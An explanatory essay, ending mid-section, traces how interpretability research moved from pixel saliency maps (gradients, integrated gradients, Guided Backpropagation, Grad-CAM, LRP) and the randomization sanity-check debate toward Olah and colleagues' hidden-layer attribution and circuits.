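# Why interpretability research moved from saliency maps to circuits

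## What is a saliency map, and how is it computed?

A saliency map is a heatmap of an image that marks the pixels that most affected a neural network's output. If a network grades photographs of the retina for eye disease, the map is supposed to show an eye doctor which spots led to the grade. In the late 2010s, these maps were the standard way to explain an image network's output. Starting in 2018, the researcher Chris Olah and several colleagues argued in the online journal Distill that the maps explain too little. They proposed studying what a network's internal units detect and how its weights connect those units into "circuits". The strength of their argument depends partly on what a saliency map measures. This varies between types of map, which is easy to miss because the pictures often look alike.

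### Image classifiers and their gradients

An image classifier takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel in a picture and outputs one number, the class score, for each of its categories ("labrador retriever", "fireboat"). The score for category $c$ and image $x$ is written $S_c(x)$. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities, but many saliency methods use the original scores, since a category's probability can rise merely because the scores of other categories fall.

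The hidden layers lie between the input and the output, and each is made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In image networks this function is usually the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the scores match the labels on a large set of example images.

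Vision networks run the same detectors at every position in an image, and each detector is called a channel. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and his colleagues picture a hidden layer as a cube of activations, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel.

The only calculus most saliency maps need is the gradient. For a pixel value $x_i$, the partial derivative $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the class score $S_c$ changes when that value changes slightly and all others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these rates for every pixel value. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training to work out how to adjust the weights, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

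Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a picture. They started from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So their map assigns each pixel the value

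$$M_i = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

taking the largest of the three colour values. Bright pixels are the ones where the smallest change would move the score the most. The maps were good enough to find objects with. In a 2013 competition to locate objects in photographs, the group drew boxes from its saliency maps and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although their network had trained only on category labels and never on the position of anything.

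### Sensitivity and attribution

A pixel can have a large gradient without contributing much to the score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The score is sensitive to the flower pixels because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the gradient as an answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?", while the person looking at the map usually wants to know what makes it a car at all.

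The first of these quantities, sensitivity, is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The second, attribution, is how much of the score a pixel accounts for. Researchers use the term "attribution method" more loosely, for any procedure that scores each input or internal unit by its contribution to an output. They generally count the plain gradient as one, even though, strictly speaking, it measures sensitivity.

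*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. Suppose a model predicts your capital in ten years as $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts invested. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if you hold $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by gradient, though both rankings are correct.

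What produced the second ranking was multiplying each gradient by the amount invested. Applied to an image, this is the method known as gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

These products add up to exactly the score in a linear model with no constant term, but generally not in a deep network. The multiplication tends to make maps look sharper, but Ancona and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph, which is one of the two factors being multiplied.

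### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input can fail completely even on a network with a single hidden neuron. The following example comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The output is $1 - 1 = 0$ at $x = 0$, rises at the same rate as $x$ until it reaches 1 at $x = 1$, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the output is therefore 1, and since $x$ is the only input, the rise from 0 should presumably be attributed to it. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is $2 \times 0 = 0$. Both methods assign no importance to $x$.

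This is saturation, in which the output has stopped responding to an input that it still depends on. At $x = 2$ the hidden neuron is off, and backpropagation passes no gradient through a ReLU that is off. But the output is 1 because that neuron is off. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that a ReLU can carry information even when it is off. The same thing can happen in a large classifier once an image contains ample evidence for a category, and the remaining gradient may then fall on pixels of little relevance. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a fireboat where they think this has happened.

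Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the gradient along a whole path of inputs. The path begins at a baseline $x'$, a reference input that should contain no signal (for images, often a black picture), and runs in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The attribution to pixel $i$ is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by how far the pixel moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

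In the example, with baseline 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is ½ and the attribution is $2 \times ½ = 1$, which is the whole change in output. Integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral.

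The method's most obvious weakness is its baseline. A pixel with the same value in the image and in the baseline gets an attribution of zero, however the network uses it, so a black baseline gives every black pixel zero attribution. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) report in *A Note About* that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are black. A network may well rely on the black pixels in the middle of a zero to tell it from an eight, but this map could not show that. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several other baselines and finds that each makes its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be missing.

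Integrated gradients also does not entirely eliminate saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) found that in real image networks, the parts of the path where the output barely changes still contribute disproportionately to the computed attribution.

Completeness also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline sets both to 0, and the actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the path. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each input's contribution over the orders in which the inputs could be added, assigns half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective. They argued, however,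 that integrated gradients were the only method of their type to satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and proves uniqueness from different sets of axioms.

### Methods that intervene in the layers

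The remaining methods in common use change what happens inside the network on the way back from the score to the pixels.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which adds one rule to the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at every ReLU that was off for the image. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, discarding anything that would push the score down. The resulting pictures are crisp, with clear outlines of eyes and fur, but they are no longer the gradient of any function. Springenberg and colleagues describe the result as an "imputed" version of the gradient.

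Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, also found that for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the Guided Backpropagation map for "cat" was nearly identical to the map for "dog". Their method, Grad-CAM, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to whole parts of objects. It weights each channel by the gradient of the class score, averaged over all the channel's positions, then sums the weighted activations and keeps only the positive part. The resulting map separates the cat from the dog but is coarse, a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used most. For finer detail, they enlarged it to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the Guided Backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

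*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the pixels. Starting at the top layer, LRP divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed, and continues down to the pixels. The total stays the same from layer to layer. A pixel's share, or relevance, can be positive (evidence for the category) or negative (evidence against it). Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which many different rules can satisfy.

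Ancona and colleagues proved that the popular epsilon rule is equivalent to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. It therefore also gives 0 on the one-neuron example. The hidden neuron is off and contributes nothing, so the constant 1 in the formula receives the entire score.

### Why the maps caught on

In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall that around 2020 interpretability "mostly meant feature saliency", at least in computer vision.

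Gradient maps caught on in large part because they are quick to compute. An alternative is to cover part of the image, run the network again and see how far the score drops. This measures a real effect, but it takes a separate run for every patch, and Ancona and colleagues mention versions that need hours for a single image. A gradient map needs one backward pass, which every deep learning library already provides. The maps also work on a finished network. Grad-CAM, for example, doesn't require engineers to change the network's layers or retrain it. Its predecessor, class activation mapping, required both, which raised classification error by about three percentage points.

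The maps were also sometimes useful. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network for sorting questions by type had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. They also found a flaw in the architecture of a chemistry network after noticing that atoms with different neighbours had identical attributions. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks even when both made the same predictions.

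The maps also looked right, though this is weaker evidence for them than it seems. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, and so may overlook methods that reflect the network better. Most viewers will accept a heatmap for "dog" that covers the dog, even if the network actually used the grass.

The first question about a saliency map is whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network actually computes. Looking at the map can't answer this, because when it highlights the background, the network may be relying on the background or the method may have gone wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that reliably told the two apart. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried a cruder check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the network's weights and looked at whether the map changed.

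Even a faithful map may not explain enough. Ancona and colleagues proved that, unless the network behaves linearly, none of the methods they compared can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of pixels, because one number per pixel cannot represent how pixels act in combination. The people who built these methods acknowledged such limits. Montavon and colleagues wrote that they sought a "functional understanding" of a network rather than a mechanistic one, and Sundararajan and colleagues ended their paper by saying that they had not addressed "the logic employed by the network". Olah's objection that pixel maps leave out the hidden layers concerns the same gap.

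## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays and made a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. Then they replaced all the network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. The two maps were almost indistinguishable. What a network learns in training is stored in its weights, so the first map probably showed nothing the network had learned about bones.

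This kind of check is based only on the assumption that a map meant to explain a model should change when the model does. Researchers can therefore run it without knowing what the correct map looks like, which nobody knows for a real network.

### The weight test and the label test

The weight test has two versions. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the output layer first and then worked downwards, so each step destroyed more of what the network had learned. In the other version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depends on. They mainly tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

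For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images and trained new networks on the result. Such a network can only memorize, so it reached over 95% accuracy on its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, they can't be explaining how images relate to labels. The researchers give the example of a map for CT scans, which explains nothing about the link between scan and diagnosis if it stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

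The paper compares maps using four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed attributions and the other using their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. All four are near 0 for unrelated random maps.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their maps showed no change in the cascading test on any network, however many layers were random. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because by SSIM its ImageNet maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

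For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several more steps of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the image. When they multiplied the same photographs by two unrelated sets of random numbers, the products still looked alike. A map from either method may therefore mostly show the photograph.

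### Why the maps resemble edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, but its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those of Guided Backpropagation. The output is also easy to mistake for an explanation, because most people would expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's outline.

Adebayo and colleagues show how edges can arise even in a network with a single convolutional layer. The network slides one filter $w$, a grid of 3 by 3 weights, over a grey image $x$, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

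$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

Write $a_{ij} = 1$ if the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on and $a_{ij} = 0$ if it is off. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

In this formula, the gradient depends only on the filter's weights and which of the nine units around the pixel are on, not directly on the pixel's brightness. In a patch of even sky, the units are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same gradient, either the sum of the nine weights or zero. At an edge, some units are on and others are off, so the sum is different and the edge shows up in the map, even if the filter hasn't been trained.

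Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. This can't be the full explanation, since plain gradients passed the weight test in those networks. The researchers conclude that the methods that failed are unsuitable for debugging a model, but present the work as a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Signs, black pixels and noise

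Whether two maps count as similar depends on how one compares them. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this objection in June 2018, before the paper described above came out. They were replying to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which had made the broader claim that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both to the eye and by rank correlation. For integrated gradients on MNIST, the correlation was close to 1.

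Sundararajan and Taly blamed two choices in the analysis. The first was to include the black pixels that fill most of an MNIST image. With a black baseline, these pixels get zero attribution in any network, so two maps agree on most pixels whatever the weights are. Even two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of each list is set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly compared only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. This is roughly chance level, since two maps made by multiplying a digit by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.424.

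The second choice was to use absolute values, which drops the signs. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. Parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network became random, and absolute values hide that change. Sundararajan and Taly tested only one method on one dataset, and they stress that they have not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy.

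In the October paper, Adebayo and colleagues responded by reporting rank correlations with and without signs, showing positive and negative attributions in different colours, and adding the other two similarity measures and the label test. They also narrowed the claim. The workshop paper had described both plain gradients and integrated gradients as remarkably consistent through much of the randomization. In the October paper, plain gradients passed, but visual inspection and the signed rank correlation gave different results for integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues still counted black pixels, though they noted that the input is most visible in the maps when an image has an empty background.

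Judging by the numbers, Sundararajan and Taly seem to be right. But people use these maps by looking at them, and with a chance level of 0.424, two maps of the same digit will look somewhat alike even if they have nothing else in common. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map whatever the model's weights are, and that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

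A map can also do well for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, pointed out that pure noise gets an excellent score. For each pair of patches $A$ and $B$ from the two maps, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the patches' average values, and the other measures whether their values vary together:

$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(A,B) + c}{\text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B) + c},$$

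where $c$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is this factor when $c$ is small. The test counts low similarity as success, so a method that outputs static looks highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they passed.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) reduced noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the image before comparing maps. The gradient methods then did clearly worse, while Guided Backpropagation's results barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. By this estimate, noise accounts for a fairly small share of the difference between methods.

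### What a randomized network still computes

Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should sometimes change little when layers are randomized. When only the top layers are randomized, the lower layers still work as trained. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the image, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave that part blank before and after randomization. In one experiment, the researchers kept the lower layers of a trained network and randomized everything above. LRP maps still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face, but not the grass or the surface of a lake.

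Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. If one group of neurons has activations ten times as strong as those of another group of the same size, and its total contribution to the next neuron is positive, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Residual networks preserve even more, because their skip connections copy activations past a layer unchanged. In one such network, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been misleading.

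These arguments apply best to partial randomization. They don't explain why the X-ray map survived the randomization of every weight.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation that could also apply to that case. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A trained network should rely on the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, because there is nothing else in the image to respond to. The two networks' maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfectly faithful. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, and ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one centred object.

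Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from one group of categories, in this case the espresso. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, while the random network's maps covered both objects. They judged this by looking at example maps, which is less worrying than usual because they knew which object the maps should highlight. They concluded that both methods pass, and that the test may be too weak to choose between them.

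### Is Guided Backpropagation's failure real?

Binder and colleagues also found a test on which Guided Backpropagation does well. They blurred the 30 regions that a map scored highest and measured how much the network's prediction weakened. The prediction should weaken sharply if the network relies on those regions. Across 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP substantially outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP. The team acknowledges that this test also has problems, because blurring produces unnatural images and other ways of altering a region would give different results.

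A good occlusion score doesn't show that Guided Backpropagation depends on what the model has learned, because a method can score well for the same reason that it is insensitive to randomizing the weights. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, Guided Backpropagation and one common form of LRP approximately return the input image.

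The idea behind the proof is geometric, with each unit's weights pictured as an arrow. In a random network the arrows point in all directions, but a ReLU switches off the units whose arrows point away from the image, so the sum of the remaining arrows points roughly towards it. The ordinary gradient adds some of these arrows with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, which destroys the alignment, whereas Guided Backpropagation drops the negative ones. Zheng and colleagues argue that this alignment with the input makes the maps easy to read and good at occlusion tests, and also makes them change little when the weights are randomised.

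*When Explanations Lie* (2019) identified a related fault in many methods that modify the backward pass. As Zheng and colleagues summarize it, one widely used LRP rule amounts to multiplying a long chain of matrices with no negative entries. The product approaches a rank-1 matrix, which can output only one pattern, scaled up or down. The map therefore looks nearly the same whichever category the backward pass started from, and using a different similarity measure would not fix this.

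One plausible way to reconcile this with Yona and Greenfeld's espresso example is that Guided Backpropagation shows which parts of the image the network carries forward through its layers, but reveals little about why the network chose one category over another. When a network has learned to ignore the baboon, it carries less of that part of the image forward, so the map changes. A network that recognizes both cats and dogs carries both forward, which would explain the near-identical "cat" and "dog" maps that Selvaraju and colleagues had seen.

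### Repairs to the test, and what its results mean

Hedström and colleagues proposed a second repair, which uses the entropy of a map's histogram to measure how disordered its values are and checks how much this rises once the whole network is random. This avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. All ten methods reacted to randomization to some degree, so they all passed in a yes-or-no sense, but all scored poorly in absolute terms and none was consistently best. In some settings, a purely random map outranked real methods. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both repairs, with averages from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

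Researchers still used the test in 2026, with varying precautions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports similarity after full randomization and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of a network and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 for a variant of LRP, which is hard to interpret because the layers below were intact. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one map looked almost unchanged by cosine similarity (0.963), but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth at close to the chance rate, so the choice of measure could decide the result.

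The most useful addition may be the control in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a weather model. The paper compares the trained model's maps with a random model's, and also compares the maps of different random models with each other. The trained and random maps were less alike than the maps from different random models were. The comparison between random models provides a baseline for the similarity score, much as the figure of 0.424 did for MNIST.

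Even with controls, passing a randomization test is weak evidence that a saliency map is faithful. A procedure that turned the weights into meaningless noise would give a different output whenever they changed, but it would explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Binder and colleagues recommend using them only to detect whether randomization has an effect, never to rank methods.

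A failure can be more informative, but only after ruling out three other explanations: that the measure missed a real change, that the randomized network still computed much the same thing, or that the correct map would have been the same anyway. The first seems unlikely for the X-ray, since the maps also looked the same to the eye, and the second doesn't apply because every weight was random. The third is harder to dismiss, because an X-ray shows little besides bones. The best reason to think the failure was real is Zheng and colleagues' proof, which covers only networks with one hidden layer but predicts the same result for them, a recognizable picture from random weights.

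## What did Olah and his co-authors think a heatmap leaves out?

Randomization tests check whether a heatmap depends on the model, but a heatmap could pass them all and still be a poor explanation. In March 2018, seven months before the *Sanity Checks* paper, Olah and six co-authors published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which described two weaknesses of the usual heatmap that have little to do with its accuracy.

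The first problem Olah and his co-authors raised is that a heatmap scores pixels, which may be the wrong thing to score. A pixel's meaning depends heavily on the pixels around it, since the same brown could belong to a dog or a sofa. Its value also changes when someone brightens the photograph, although the dog stays the same. And a single colour value is far from a concept like "labrador retriever", so a viewer learns little from knowing that one pixel contributed to that label.

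The second weakness is how little the map displays. It covers one class at a time, and the viewer can't select a point to get more detail. It also leaves out the hidden layers. A bright patch over a dog's head may mean the network detected ears, a snout or fur, and the map looks the same in each case.

Olah and his co-authors thought researchers had concentrated on the input and output layers because those have an obvious meaning (colours in the input, labels in the output). A hidden neuron has only an index and an activation. In their announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan point out that "neuron 538 fired a little bit" is not much help even to an expert. To apply attribution to the hidden layers, they first had to make those neurons understandable to people.

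### Attribution inside the network

They ran their main example, a photograph of a labrador, through GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so it is a favourable case.

They began by pairing each neuron with a picture of what excites it, made by adjusting an image until the neuron responds strongly. They then sorted the pictures by how active each neuron was on the photograph. This gave a list of what the network detected, such as floppy ears, a dog's snout or fur, which they called a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings.

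The dictionary lists what the network detected but not whether it mattered for the label. For that they used attribution. Write $a_{p,k}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$ in a hidden layer. Its contribution to the class score is estimated as

$$R_{p,k} = a_{p,k} \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_{p,k}}.$$

This is gradient times input, one of the simplest attribution formulas, so the article keeps attribution but scores hidden activations instead of pixels. Olah and his co-authors say almost any other attribution method could replace this one, and that better methods would improve their displays.

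Adding up $R_{p,k}$ over all channels gives one score per position, which is a coarse saliency map of the hidden layer. Olah and his co-authors computed these scores for all 1,000 classes and compressed them into a single coloured map, so a viewer can point at a position and see which classes it supports. For these maps they also altered the backward pass, because GoogLeNet's max pooling makes the gradients noisy. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, and the ordinary gradient goes entirely to that one. They divided the gradient among the neighbours in proportion to their activations instead. The result is no longer the exact gradient, so plain gradients' good results in the randomization tests don't necessarily apply to it.

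Adding up over positions instead gives one score per channel, so the viewer can see that a floppy-ear detector fired and that it raised the score for "labrador retriever". Clicking on the channel shows which channels in the layer below contributed most to it and which channels it supports in the layer above. A heatmap of pixels shows neither the channel's effect on the score nor its connections to other channels.

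Both sums lose information. If one channel at some position contributes +3 to the score and another contributes −3, the position gets a total of 0, the same as a patch of blank wall. Scoring every neuron separately avoids this, but a layer has tens of thousands of neurons, and even its hundreds of channels are too many for most people to read through.

Their compromise was matrix factorization. They flattened the layer's cube of activations into a table $A$, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it as a product of two much smaller tables,

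$$A \approx WH,$$

where no entry in either table is negative. Each column of $W$ shows where in the image a group is active, and the matching row of $H$ lists the channels that make it up. The labrador then comes out as a handful of groups instead of thousands of neurons. The groups fit only that photograph, and a new image needs a new set.

The factorization can approximate gradients or attributions instead of activations. Olah and his co-authors suggest using gradients to find what would change the network's behaviour, and attributions to find what caused its present behaviour. A person using the display still has to choose between sensitivity and attribution, as they would with pixels.

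### The authors' own doubts

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes its displays as speculative and includes a section on whether they can be trusted. One concern is that a neuron may not mean the same thing in every image. Olah and his co-authors had found many GoogLeNet neurons that seemed to have a consistent meaning, but also many without a clear one, including polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things such as cats and cars. An icon of a cat next to such a neuron would mislead the viewer whenever the neuron was responding to a car.

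Olah and his co-authors also worried about attribution itself. They acknowledged that recent work had found many attribution methods unreliable, and wondered whether the whole idea might be flawed because inputs can interact. When inputs interact, attribution can be path-dependent, so the credit each input gets depends on the route from the baseline to the actual input.

A small example, invented here and not taken from the article, shows how this happens. Take a neuron that computes

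$$\text{AND}(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The function's output is 0 when both inputs are 0, and 1 when both are 1. If $x_1$ is raised first, the output doesn't change until $x_2$ is raised too, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The reverse order gives all the credit to $x_1$. Integrated gradients avoids choosing an order by raising both inputs together, which gives each half the credit.

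Olah and his co-authors thought path dependence was not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping from one to the next is "essentially linear". A neuron first computes a weighted sum, $z = \sum_i w_i a_i + b$, in which each activation contributes exactly $w_i a_i$ whatever the order. Their view seems right for the sum, but less so once the ReLU is included, since AND is a single neuron and is still path-dependent. For layers further apart, they reported from experience, not measurement, that attribution from high-level features to the output was much more consistent than attribution to the input. They also suggested that a display could show how path-dependent each attribution is, which would have let a viewer see the problem with AND.

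### Can a faithful heatmap leave the mechanism open?

Suppose everyone agreed on how to divide the credit. The resulting map could still fit very different computations. To extend the invented example, compare AND with two other functions:

$$\text{OR}(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{mean}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}.$$

With a baseline of (0,0), integrated gradients produces the same map for all three at (1,1), although the functions behave differently at (1,0).

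| Function | Output at (1,1) | Integrated gradients at (1,1) | Plain gradient at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) | Integrated gradients at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| OR | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Mean | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |

The maps must agree because each function treats its two inputs alike, so the inputs get equal shares, and completeness makes the shares add up to the change in output, which is 1. The Shapley value gives the same answer for the same reasons. Both methods correctly attribute half of the output to each input in each case, but this doesn't show whether the network needs both inputs, needs either one, or averages them.

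The example is weaker than it first looks because it relies on a single map. A second map at (1,0) distinguishes the three functions, as do plain gradients at (1,1). One could also easily run the network at (1,0) and look at the output. With thousands of pixels, nobody can try every combination, but in principle more maps narrow down which function the network computes.

More maps don't help, however, when two networks compute the same function in different ways. For inputs that are never negative, the smaller of two numbers is both

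$$x_1 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad x_2 - \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

With inputs 1 and 3, the hidden neuron in the first version is off. In the second, its activation is 2, which the network subtracts from 3. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so it produces identical maps for the two networks at every input.

Sundararajan and colleagues considered this a virtue. They made it an axiom, which they called implementation invariance, and criticized LRP for violating it. They have a good case if the question is which inputs mattered, since two networks that always give the same answers should presumably get the same explanation. But someone who wants to know how a network arrives at its answers is asking about its implementation, which a map that satisfies the axiom can't show.

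Attribution to hidden neurons does distinguish the two versions. Activation times gradient gives the hidden neuron 0 in the first and $2 \times (-1) = -2$ in the second. This supports Olah's decision to move attribution inside the network, but it doesn't fully explain the mechanism. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example are a floppy-ear channel and a snout channel, integrated gradients still gives each of them 0.5, so the viewer doesn't know whether the network needs both to recognize a labrador. Activation times gradient separates the three functions, but it gives both channels 0 for OR, where the output has saturated. To see how the network combines the channels, one has to look at the weights and the bias, as Olah set out to do in his later work on circuits.

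### Is it enough to know which inputs mattered?

Defenders of attribution can reply that many people never ask about the mechanism. A doctor may only want to know whether a network that grades retina photographs based its grade on the lesions. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the attributions fall on a few spots that seem to be lesions, and are positive around the edges and negative inside. The doctor can check these attributions against the photograph without knowing anything about neurons.

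The best-known success of this kind is *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The researchers compared two classifiers that both recognized horses well, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. LRP heatmaps for one of them, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. Heatmaps for the other, an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier, highlighted the lower left corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. The tag had gone unnoticed even though the dataset was widely used.

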